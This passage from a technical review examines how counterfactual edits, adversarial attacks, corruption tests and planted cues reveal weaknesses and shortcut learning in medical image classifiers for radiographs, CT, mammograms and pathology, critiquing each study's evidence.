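2. Decode the code, run the classifier on the result, and compute how fast the score changes with each number in the code: g = ∂f(D(z)) / ∂z.
3. Move the code against this gradient by an amount λ: z_λ = z − λg.
4. Decode the new code: x_λ = D(z_λ).
5. Adjust λ until the score has fallen by the desired amount, then compare the new film with D(z), the rebuilt version of the original.

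The comparison uses D(z) because an autoencoder loses some detail even when the code is unchanged. The researchers produce a series of films with progressively lower scores and show them as an animation. For a still picture, they take the largest difference at each pixel across the series.

Latent shift uses nearly the same calculation as an adversarial attack, since both follow the gradient of a fixed classifier, although the poster for *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* calls the method the opposite of one. PGD can change every pixel separately, while latent shift can only make changes that the decoder can produce.

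The altered regions overlapped little with the outlines of the disease, even for reasonably accurate classifiers. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a reader study that the classifiers were generally using the correct features. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes the study, in which two radiologists rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that each of 240 positive predictions was correct. Half of the predictions were false. Compared with traditional explanations, latent shift raised the radiologists' confidence by 0.15 points for true positives (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points for false positives (p = 0.57).

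A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. Here confidence in wrong predictions did not fall, and the two effects differ by only 0.11 points. If each effect comes from 240 ratings, which fits the reported p-values, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratings are also indirect evidence about features, since a radiologist can trust a correct prediction without knowing how the classifier reached it.

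In *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025) extended the method to CT. Processing a whole scan at once takes too much memory, so they encoded it slice by slice and changed only a few neighbouring slices at a time. They trained the autoencoder on 1.4 million slices and tested the method on a classifier for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The classifier's average score was 0.24 on 77 scans with an effusion and 0.05 on 322 scans without one. Editing the scans with an effusion lowered their average to 0.15, about halfway to the average for scans without one.

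On one of these scans, the edit visibly reduced the fluid, which the researchers take as evidence that the classifier uses appropriate features. A plain gradient map also highlighted the fluid, while Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did not. The gradient map's agreement isn't independent confirmation, because latent shift passes the same gradient through the decoder. The researchers acknowledge that the maps conflict unless one assumes the classifier uses the fluid.

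### Diffusion edits

Recent studies often use diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from images, usually guided by a text description. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) use one to make realistic edits that are supposed to leave the diagnosis unchanged. They encode the radiograph, add noise to the encoded image, have the diffusion model remove the noise, and decode the result. The text description is "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where *t* is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts how the text encoder represents this description until the classifier gives a wrong answer, while the diffusion model and the classifier stay fixed.

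The table gives the area under the ROC curve for three classifiers on two tasks: detecting atelectasis and recognising 15 findings at once.

| Task and network | Unaltered | PGD | Diffusion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 15 findings, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
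| 15 findings, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 findings, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Pal and colleagues measured realism in three ways, and the diffusion edits scored best on all of them. Structural similarity to the original was 0.91 for the diffusion edits, 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for FGSM. On the other two measures, lower is better. LPIPS, which compares two images by the activity they produce inside a network, was 0.17 for the diffusion edits and 0.61 for PGD. FID, which compares two sets of images in a similar way, was 51 for the diffusion edits and 86 for PGD.

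They conclude that the diffusion attack is stronger and more realistic than pixel attacks, but their pixel attacks were suspiciously poor. PGD visibly altered the films and still left ResNet at 0.75 for atelectasis, whereas Ma and colleagues had reduced accuracy to nearly zero with much smaller changes. A well-tuned PGD attack would probably have beaten the diffusion attack on both strength and similarity to the original films.

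The diffusion attack also failed on many films. If it had pushed every atelectasis score to the wrong side of 0.5, the area under the ROC curve would have been 0 instead of 0.39 to 0.56.

Some of the drop may not come from the attack. Encoding, adding noise and decoding alter the film even without an optimised description, and the classifiers may do worse on any film that has been through this process. The researchers could measure this effect by running the same films through the generator with an ordinary description, but they report no such control.

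A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis films and 73.8% of the films with several findings. Where the reading changed, the edit may have altered the visible disease, in which case a different answer from the classifier is not an error. Some readings may also have changed by chance, because a reader does not always give the same answer twice. Pal and colleagues say the assessment needs more radiologists and a measure of how well they agree.

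Smoothing or JPEG compression hardly helped against the diffusion edits. For EfficientNet with 15 findings, either one raised the area only from 0.44 to 0.46. Retraining with a large share of edited films raised it to 0.54, still far below the 0.80 for unaltered films. Smoothing and compression may have helped so little because the edits contain little fine noise, or because the generator itself lowers accuracy, in which case removing an adversarial pattern would not restore it.

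### Films generated from edited reports

*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) edits the radiologist's report instead of the film. It searches each report for 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule", "effusion" or "enlarged heart", which belong to six labels, including "healthy" and "cancer". It then changes the list of concepts, swaps sentences in the report to match, and uses a diffusion model to generate a new film from the edited report. The method does not need access to the classifier.

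The researchers edited chest films in two ways. The first replaces a sign of a disease with another sign of the same disease, so the classifier's answer should stay the same. The second adds a sign of another disease, and the classifier counts as correct only if its top two labels are those two diseases. They made 14,360 edited films from 3,590 test films and tested seven networks on them. On average, the networks failed on 47.3% of films with the first kind of edit, 88.2% of films with the second and 80.1% overall.

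The 88.2% is less alarming than it seems because the scoring rule is very strict. Six labels form 15 possible pairs, so a program that guessed a pair at random would fail 93.3% of the time. More than half of these films also started from a healthy patient's report. For those films, the stated rule requires a network to rank "healthy" and the added disease as its top two labels, even though a patient with signs of pneumonia isn't healthy.

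The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on this rule, and it fell from between 0.65 and 0.85 to between 0.52 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. Either the networks failed to recognise the disease or the generator failed to draw it. Rafferty and colleagues don't report having a radiologist check the films or testing the networks on films generated from unedited reports, so their results don't show which explanation is right. They observe that some of the networks most resistant to pixel attacks were the least resistant to theirs, but the seven failure rates all lie between 76% and 82%, a narrow range for ranking them.

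These films are also not strictly edits. The generator receives only the text, so it produces an image of a new chest, and nobody can compare that image with the original to find out what changed the classifier's output.

### Removing a nodule from a radiograph

Inpainting allows a much more specific test. A network receives a film with a small square blanked out and fills the square with tissue that fits the surroundings. Gündel, Setio and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting and Leveraging Nodule Features with Lung Inpainting for Local Feature Augmentation*, trained such a network on a million patches from films without nodules, so when they blanked out a nodule, the network filled the gap with ordinary lung.

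They then inpainted one patch after another across two films and recorded the classifier's score each time. The score dropped sharply when the patch covered a nodule and stayed stable elsewhere. This deletion test fills each patch with realistic image content, so it largely avoids the problem that Poolpol and colleagues found with black patches.

The researchers subtracted the inpainted patch from the original to isolate each nodule. They rotated or flipped the extracted nodules, placed them at random positions in the lungs of films without nodules, and retrained the classifier. With all 79,011 training films, the area under the curve rose from 0.792 to 0.805. With a tenth of the films, it rose from 0.667 to 0.705. Ordinary flipping and rotation of whole films raised it only to 0.795 and 0.681, respectively.

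The researchers used the classifier itself to confirm that a nodule was gone. They kept a patch only if the inpainted film scored below 0.5, and 178 nodules passed. This check may be good enough for making training data, but it is circular as a test of the classifier. If the nodule had completely disappeared but the score stayed high because the classifier relied on something else, the check would reject the film as a failed removal, although this is the case a tester wants to find. A film on which the classifier had missed the nodule from the start would pass even if the nodule were still visible. Gündel and colleagues suggest that a radiologist's review could reduce the number of rejected nodules.

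### Searching for nodules that a detector misses

Liu, Setio and colleagues (2020), in *No Surprises*, combined a generator with PGD to find nodules that a CT detector overlooks. The generator *G* turns a latent code *z* into a nodule, and the program blends the nodule into a piece of a real scan, *x*. PGD then changes the code instead of the pixels:

max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( f( G(z + δ) ⊕ x ), nodule )

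Here ⊕ means blending, and *f* is the part of the detector that scores possible nodules. The search took 20 steps, with a budget of 0.15 in latent space.

The detector's average score was 0.82 on randomly generated nodules and 0.53 on the nodules found by the search. These tended to be smaller than the real ones, and many had a hazy part that radiologists call ground glass. Such nodules were rare in the real data. A radiologist can understand this result and act on it, for example by collecting more scans with small, hazy nodules.

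The researchers retrained the scoring network with these nodules and, separately, with adversarial noise. They tested it on 174 difficult scans from their own collection and 272 from an American lung-screening trial. The table gives the average sensitivity at seven false-alarm rates, from one false mark per eight scans to eight false marks per scan.

| Added to the training data | Own collection | Screening trial |
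|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| Randomly generated nodules | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Nodules found by the search | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial noise | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| Random noise | 92.0% | 86.3% |

On the screening scans, the searched nodules raised sensitivity most at the lowest false-alarm rate, one per eight scans, where it rose from 53.7% to 74.4%. The averages have wide confidence intervals (74% to 92% before, 81% to 94% after), so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On the researchers' own collection, random noise, which needs no search, did slightly better than the searched nodules.

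The two kinds of training data protected against different failures. Adversarial noise on real nodules lowered the original network's average score from 0.86 to 0.25. The score of the network retrained on searched nodules fell to 0.37, while that of the network retrained on noise stayed at 0.91. Liu and colleagues computed their adversarial training patches on the original network. If the noise in this test also came from that network, the 0.91 would overstate the noise-trained network's stability.

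### Altered mammograms and what radiologists noticed

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used two generative adversarial networks to edit mammograms. In this type of network, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. One generator added signs of cancer to negative images, and the other removed them from images of women with confirmed cancer.

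Before editing, the classifier was correct on 44 of 74 positive images and 319 of 364 negative ones. Editing changed its classification of 42 of those 44 positive images (95.5%) and 209 of those 319 negative ones (65.5%), or 251 of 363 overall (69.1%).

Zhou and colleagues say that these images fooled the classifier. They also gave each edited image the opposite label from the original, so that a cancer image with the cancer removed counted as negative. With these labels, the classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on the real images. The classifier therefore agreed better with the intended labels of the edited images than with the diagnoses of the real ones.

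Whether this is a failure depends on whether the correct answer describes the woman or the image. The woman still has cancer, so a negative result would harm her, which is what matters in a security study. But if the edit removed every visible sign of the cancer, "negative" is the right answer for the image, and the result isn't evidence of a weakness in the classifier. By the definitions above, these edited images are closer to counterfactual images than to adversarial examples.

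Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them edited, and judged whether each was real. They repeated the task with 440 new images after studying 100 pairs of real and edited images. The table gives the share of images they identified correctly.

| Reader (experience) | Edited, before | Real, before | Edited, after | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
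| 2 (13 years) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The headline range of 29% to 71% covers only the edited images in the first round, and should be read alongside the figures for real images. Reader 2 spotted more edited images than Reader 3 but failed to recognise 35% of the real ones as real, while Reader 3 recognised them all. Reader 5 was barely better than guessing. Studying the pairs clearly helped only Reader 3. Reader 2 became more suspicious of every image, and Reader 5 then rejected real images more often than edited ones.

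The study measures how well the radiologists recognise edited images. Because they did not have to make a diagnosis, it can't show whether they would have agreed with the classifier's new classifications. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect on diagnosis to later work.

### How a generator can mislead

An edited image depends on the generator as well as the classifier. For example, a linear classifier might take five pixels as input, while the decoder has only two controls. Control A brightens pixels 1, 2 and 5 together, and control B brightens pixels 3 and 4 together.

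| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 0 | |
| Control A | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Control B | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose pixels 1 and 2 show a nodule and pixel 5 shows the edge of the heart. To lower the score by 1, latent shift turns control A down by 0.5. The nodule becomes fainter, as a tester would hope, but so does the edge of the heart, which doesn't affect the classifier's score. This happens because the decoder can't change one without the other.

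The edit also hides the pattern the classifier is most sensitive to. A pixel attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers the score by 1.2, and pixels 3 and 4 account for 1.0 of this. Latent shift does not change these two pixels, because control B can only move them in the same direction and their effects cancel out. A radiologist looking at the edited film would conclude that the classifier relies on the nodule. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their CT study, noting that the decoder may be unable to produce some features and may tie others to unrelated ones.

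A reassuring edit is therefore weaker evidence than a suspicious one. If the nodule fades as the score falls, the classifier may still rely on something else that the decoder can't draw. If the score falls while the nodule stays the same, some other change in the image must be lowering it, although that change may be a side effect of the generator.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, found signs of such side effects in brain MRI and skin images. The images differed from one another much less after editing with a generative adversarial network than before. The generator had apparently learned to turn nearly every image into the same picture, which changes the classifier's answer but reveals little about the individual patient.

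The correct label for an edited image is also uncertain. A CT scan or a biopsy can settle whether a real patient has a nodule or cancer, but no patient corresponds to an edited image. Researchers can only assume that the edit did what they intended, run another classifier on the image, or ask a radiologist. Liu and colleagues' search has the same problem, because it favors any change that lowers the detector's score, which can include making a nodule so faint that it no longer counts as one.

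### Expert review, restricted edits and planted cues

Radiologists can at least establish what an edited film appears to show. A useful study would mix original films, edited films and films that went through the generator unedited, and ask several radiologists to diagnose each one without knowing which kind it was. The originals would show how often readings change by chance, and the films that went through the generator unedited would show the generator's own effect. None of the reader studies above has this design. Even a study that did would be limited by the radiologists' accuracy, because radiologists miss many small nodules on real films.

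Restricting the edit to a small region makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the classification. Inpainting edits only a square, and the CT version of latent shift edits only a few slices. Kelly and colleagues also restrict the edit, but they use no generator. For an image classified as healthy, their program finds the most similar image classified as diseased and identifies the pixels that were sufficient, or sufficient and necessary, for that classification. It then shifts the values in a small region of the healthy image towards those of the identified pixels. If the classification doesn't change, the program enlarges the region.

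With the stricter set of pixels, the method changed the classifier's answer on 85% of the brain images while keeping the total change within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. It succeeded on 67% of the skin images, with a looser limit of 0.48. The two comparison generators did worse under tight limits, but the comparison favours a method that stops at the first successful change. With looser limits, both outperformed it on skin images.

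The small edits don't have to look like disease. Kelly and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a classifier that labels an image "tumour" after a change that isn't a tumour has a weakness. But more artificial edits are closer to pixel noise and harder for a doctor to interpret. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

A tester can also check the generator with a cue whose effect she knows. She could add a small bright square to every training film with a nodule, train a classifier, and confirm that the square alone raises its score. If latent shift then leaves the square in place, it has failed to reveal a feature that affects the score. Cohen and colleagues ran a less demanding check on CT, using a network whose output was the amount of lung it had marked. The edits made the lungs smaller, as they should. But lungs are large and vary a lot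 between patients, so this result gives little assurance that the method would reveal the effect of a nodule or a marker.

Another approach is to choose the edit in advance and not let the classifier guide it. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator called RadCF that changes one named attribute of a film, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. A tester can then see whether a disease score moves when only the beam direction should have changed, and the researchers report that such edits can reveal shortcuts. They evaluate the generator by four properties:

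- *Effectiveness:* separate classifiers confirm that the chosen attribute changed and the others did not.
- *Composition:* an edit that asks for no change returns the original film.
- *Reversibility:* making an edit and then undoing it also returns the original film.
- *Realism:* the edited films resemble real ones as a group.

When RadCF changed the beam direction, a separate classifier recognised the new direction on 99.6% of films. Another classifier correctly judged whether a pleural effusion was present on 72.6% of the same films, compared with 76.2% for the best competing generator. Measuring how much evidence of the effusion the edit destroyed requires comparing these figures with the second classifier's accuracy on the unedited films. That classifier may itself rely on shortcuts, so its results are weaker evidence than a radiologist's reading.

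## Whether these checks predict errors on ordinary hospital images

A hospital that installs a classifier needs to know how often it will be wrong on unaltered films from the hospital's own scanners and patients. These films usually differ somewhat from the ones the developers used, which researchers call a distribution shift. There is little evidence that networks that fail an adversarial check also make more errors after a distribution shift, and either failure can occur without the other. If the two were linked, the check would be an easy way to warn hospitals of such errors.

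### Why the worst case and the average case differ

The earlier linear classifier, with 65,536 pixels and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, shows how large the difference can be. On a film with a *z* of 1, a worst-case change of 0.39 of a grey level per pixel reverses its answer. If the film instead gets random noise with a standard deviation of σ grey levels at each pixel, the probability of a reversal is

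P = Φ(−99.6 / σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard normal curve to the left of *t*.

| Random noise per pixel (σ) | Films on which the answer changes |
|---|---|
| 10 grey levels | about 1 in 10²³ |
| 30 grey levels | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 40 grey levels | about 1 in 160 |
| 100 grey levels | about 1 in 6 |

Noise can change the film in 65,536 independent directions, and only one of them affects the score. Random noise would therefore almost never produce an adversarial example, even though one lies less than half a grey level away from the film.

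Besides adding random noise, a new scanner may make every film darker, which is a change in one consistent direction. Suppose a second classifier gives the same film the same score and has weights of the same size, but 55% of them are positive instead of 50%.

| | Half the weights positive | 55% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case change | 0.39 grey level | 0.39 grey level |
| Reversals under random noise, σ = 10 | practically none | practically none |
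| *z* after darkening the film by 10 levels | 1 | −1.57 |

The effects of darkening cancel out in the first classifier but not in the second, which therefore misses the nodule. An adversarial check would rate the two as equal because the worst case depends on the sizes of the weights, while the effect of darkening depends on their sum.

If a check shows that no change within a given budget can reverse the classifier's answer, ordinary variation within that budget cannot reverse it either. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and a new scanner can easily change pixels by more than a few grey levels.

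### Random and optimised noise in CT

Shen, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Deep Learning based Lung Nodule Classification*, studied how noise affects a network that classifies nodules on CT as benign or malignant. In results first presented in 2019, the network was trained on 858 nodule images and classified 85% of test images correctly. Random noise of 10 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale, on which water is 0 and air about −1,000) changed 1.5% of its answers, while noise found by an optimised search changed 12.8%. For some nodules, the search changed the answer from every starting point with noise of only 1 unit.

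If both kinds of noise had the same limit, a perfect search would find every nodule whose classification random noise can reverse, plus many others. A nodule found by the search would then have roughly a one in nine chance of being reclassified under a single sample of random noise. The search may be useful for picking out images to double-check, but it gives a poor estimate of the error rate. The 12.8% is also low compared with PGD's near-total success on other medical networks, so the search may have missed some vulnerable nodules.

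The CT nodule detector of Liu and colleagues shows a wider gap. Its scoring network mostly gave average scores below 0.22 to patches of pure random noise. Noise computed with PGD raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.90 in the two settings tested, although these patches contained no nodules either. Liu and colleagues then retrained the network with Poisson noise, which imitates the random variation in the number of X-rays that reach a scanner's detector. The scores for the adversarial patches fell to 0.23 and 0.34, but the network became hardly more stable under Poisson noise itself.

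A nodule detector can be stable under ordinary noise. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* describes a CT detector that performed steadily on phantoms as the radiation dose, and therefore the noise, changed. Its developers think training on carefully annotated scans from several institutions may explain this. The phantom tests are good evidence about dose, but they don't show how the detector would perform under worst-case changes to an image.

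### Probabilistic robustness

Some researchers would rather measure how common the bad points are than whether one exists. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define the probabilistic robustness of an image *x* as

R(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ of size at most γ

where *y* is the correct label. The tester has to choose how to draw δ, for example as noise, blur or a change in brightness. In the linear example, with noise of 40 grey levels and no limit on its size, R is 99.4%.

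R is easy to estimate by sampling. If a tester draws 1,000 random perturbations and the classifier's answer never changes, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that kind of perturbation is below about 0.3%, but she learns almost nothing about the worst case.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao measured R on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. Their ResNet-18 correctly classified 90.7% of the unaltered images.

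| Change to the image | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-focus blur | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Higher brightness | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Lower brightness | 76.8% | 77.0% |

They argue that this measure is more relevant to practice than worst-case robustness. That seems right, but the figures assume that every image has the defect, so they are not yet error rates for a hospital. If 2% of a laboratory's images had motion blur of this severity and the rest were clean, ResNet-18 would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy overall. A realistic figure would require measuring how often each defect occurs and how severe it is.

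The researchers report no adversarial scores for these networks, so the study can't show whether an attack would have predicted the results. Experiments by Mouton and colleagues give more support to such a link, since adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images in four of their five collections.

### Carrying robustness to an unseen hospital

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise tumour in tissue images from four hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital not used in training. They used ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training, the latter with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

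| Training | Training hospitals, unaltered | New hospital, unaltered | New hospital, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 93.6% | 90.5% | 67.6% |

The ordinary network, which failed nearly every attack, had the highest accuracy at the new hospital. Accuracy there varied by about 2 points between training runs, so the ranking could be due to chance. The drop in accuracy from the original hospital is better evidence, and it was 3.9 points for the ordinary network and 3.9 and 3.1 for the other two. The drops were nearly the same even though the networks differed greatly in adversarial robustness.

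Alhamoud and colleagues found the same thing more clearly on four collections of everyday pictures. In all four, the ordinarily trained network was the most accurate on a kind of picture it had not seen in training. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, it scored 44.1%, while the adversarially trained networks scored 27.5% and 25.3%.

The robustness itself did partly carry over. Networks that withstood more attacks on images from the training hospitals also withstood more on images from the new one. With PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 83.3% at the training hospitals and 61.0% at the new one. A tester who measures robustness only on the developer's images will probably overestimate it.

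The same is true of certified robustness. The researchers used randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. The average guaranteed radius shrank by only about 6% between familiar and unfamiliar everyday pictures. At the unseen hospital, it shrank by four times as much, which the researchers call concerning. Each guarantee is still valid for its own image, but a hospital can't assume that its images will get guarantees as wide as those in the developer's report. It would need to compute them on its own images.

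This evidence comes from one tissue task and one new hospital, and the networks differ in training as well as fragility. A more direct test would take many ordinarily trained networks of equal accuracy, measure how small a change reverses their classifications, and check whether the more fragile ones make more errors at other hospitals. There is some evidence of a link for individual images. Joel and colleagues found that images whose classifications were easiest to reverse were also misclassified more often, though those images came from the same source as the training data.

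### A stable classifier that reads a marker

Reliance on a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker, is the most serious failure that tests with small perturbations can miss. For example, a classifier might average the brightness of a 20 × 20 pixel square in the corner of the film and report disease if the average is above 130. One hospital prints a marker there with a brightness of 230, while the same corner on other hospitals' films is background with a brightness of 30. In the developer's collection, all the patients with the disease come from the hospital with the marker, and all the healthy patients come from another.

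This classifier is right on every film in the collection. An attack limited to changes of 8 grey levels can move the average by at most 8, and reversing an answer takes a change of 100, so the classifier would come first in almost any ranking by adversarial robustness. Yet it would label every patient healthy at a hospital that prints no marker.

The location of an adversarial change can still be informative. If the tester raised the budget until the answer changed, she would find the entire change in one corner, because no pixels outside it affect the score. A real network usually combines a marker with many other patterns, so the change probably wouldn't be confined to the marker.

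### COVID-19 radiographs

In 2020, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest films with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network to find out what it had learned. As in the original studies, the positive and negative films came from different sources. The 408 positive films came from journal figures and websites, and the negative collection of 112,120 films came from one US hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

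The researchers first ran an external test on films from the Valencia region of Spain and estimated that the network lost half its predictive performance. They also trained a network on the Spanish films and tested it on the first collection. They expected fewer shortcuts in films from a single region, but found a similar drop. The Spanish positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one, and the collections covered different periods.

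The researchers checked some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The researchers also tried counting Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which made the labels more like those of the journal figures, but this didn't help either. Shortcuts remained the best explanation, but the external test couldn't identify them.

DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that starts from many real films instead of one blank image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the film, the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and arrows left over from journal figures.

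DeGrave and colleagues next trained a pair of generators to turn negative films into positive-looking ones and back. The generators changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. They had learned from the films, not from the classifiers, so their edits show which differences a classifier could learn. The classifiers assigned the edited films to the new class. DeGrave and colleagues infer that the edits had changed most of the features the classifiers used, which goes a little too far, since an edit only has to change enough of them to move a classifier's score across the threshold.

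The most convincing evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers manually swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film gets the negative film's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
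| Negative film gets the positive film's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative film moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the second edit multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. These figures show that a marker can dominate a classifier's answer, but they come from individual films, so they don't show that this usually happens.

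DeGrave and colleagues also explain why even the external test may have overstated their networks' performance. Suppose men make up 60% of the positive patients and 40% of the negative ones at both hospitals, with equal numbers of positive and negative films. A classifier that recognises only the patient's sex is right 60% of the time at each hospital, so the external test shows no drop in accuracy. They showed that networks can recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on films from new hospitals, and they conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining half depended on cues shared between hospitals.

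Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network separates a collection's positive films from its negative ones, the cue is a possible shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that the networks were not trained to detect.

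### Planting a false cue

DeGrave and colleagues had to work out what the shortcut was. Other researchers plant a known shortcut and test whether explanations reveal it. The question matters because accuracy hardly helps to detect reliance on a shortcut when the test films come from the same source as the training films, as Sun, Koch and Baumgartner point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023).

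Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from radiographs of the hand. They pasted a hospital tag onto the films of all children who had not reached puberty. In other versions the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To make sure that a network had learned the cue, they computed

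spurious score = share of films that move to class *j* when the cue is added

counting only films without the cue that the network had put in some other class. They treated a network as dependent on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as a sound control if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps of tagged films with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The figures are structural similarities.

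| Heat map | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network did not. Highlighting over a hospital's tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably indicated the problem. Someone who looked only at films without the tag would have had no reason to suspect it.

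Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a network before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When nobody had warned them about false cues, the median rating for a network that relied on such a cue was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation tested. The researchers conclude that the explanations were ineffective, since a 3 is not a rejection. I would put it less strongly, because the explanations did make people somewhat warier.

 

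Once people knew which cues to look for, only TCAV led them to reject the defective network, with a median rating of 2. In TCAV, the user names a concept, such as "tag", and the program measures how strongly it affects the score. These people were rating dog-breed classifiers, and radiologists may behave differently because they know what a hospital tag looks like and that it isn't evidence.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), measures how much information an explanation contains about whether a network depends on a false cue. It finds that explanations often contain a lot of this information, but in forms that people can't see. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that part of the problem is how people read the maps.

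In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note that a heat map can miss a dependence on the size of an object or on the colours of the whole image, and can't highlight something that is absent. They instead show an expert pairs of original and counterfactual images. The expert decides whether each edit changed the real sign of the class, and they use the share of edits that did to evaluate the network.

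Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, planted strong cues in small image collections and compared methods for correcting the networks. They kept the cue in the validation images too, as it would be for a developer with a single source of data. Several of the methods require information about which images contain the cue. They tried to identify these images automatically with SpRAy, which groups large numbers of heat maps by appearance, but it worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images lacked the usual link between cue and label. The method based on counterfactual images improved the networks most consistently, but Bender helped develop it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

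A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular cue can confirm it without a heat map. She can add the cue to films or remove it and record the score, as in the spurious score and the marker swap, but she has to think of the cue first, which is the difficult part.

### What each test can find

| Test | Finds | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Errors on real films from another hospital | Shortcuts that work at both hospitals |
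| Subgroup testing | Errors concentrated in one group of patients or films | Groups that nobody recorded, or that are too small |
| Corruption tests | Errors from blur, noise or changed brightness | Changes that nobody simulated |
| Adding or removing a cue | Dependence on that cue | Cues that nobody suspected |
| Adversarial check | Small changes that reverse an answer, in any direction | Stable shortcuts and large shifts |

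Subgroup testing can expose a shortcut without films from another hospital, as long as the test set includes some films on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose a test set has 500 films with the disease, 475 of them with a marker, and 500 without it, 25 of them with a marker. A classifier that relies only on the marker is right on 950 of the 1,000 films but wrong on all 50 that have the marker or the disease but not both. A set a tenth as large would have only five such films, which is the shortage that Delzer and Bender describe. If a network got three of those five wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on such films would run from about 15% to 95%.

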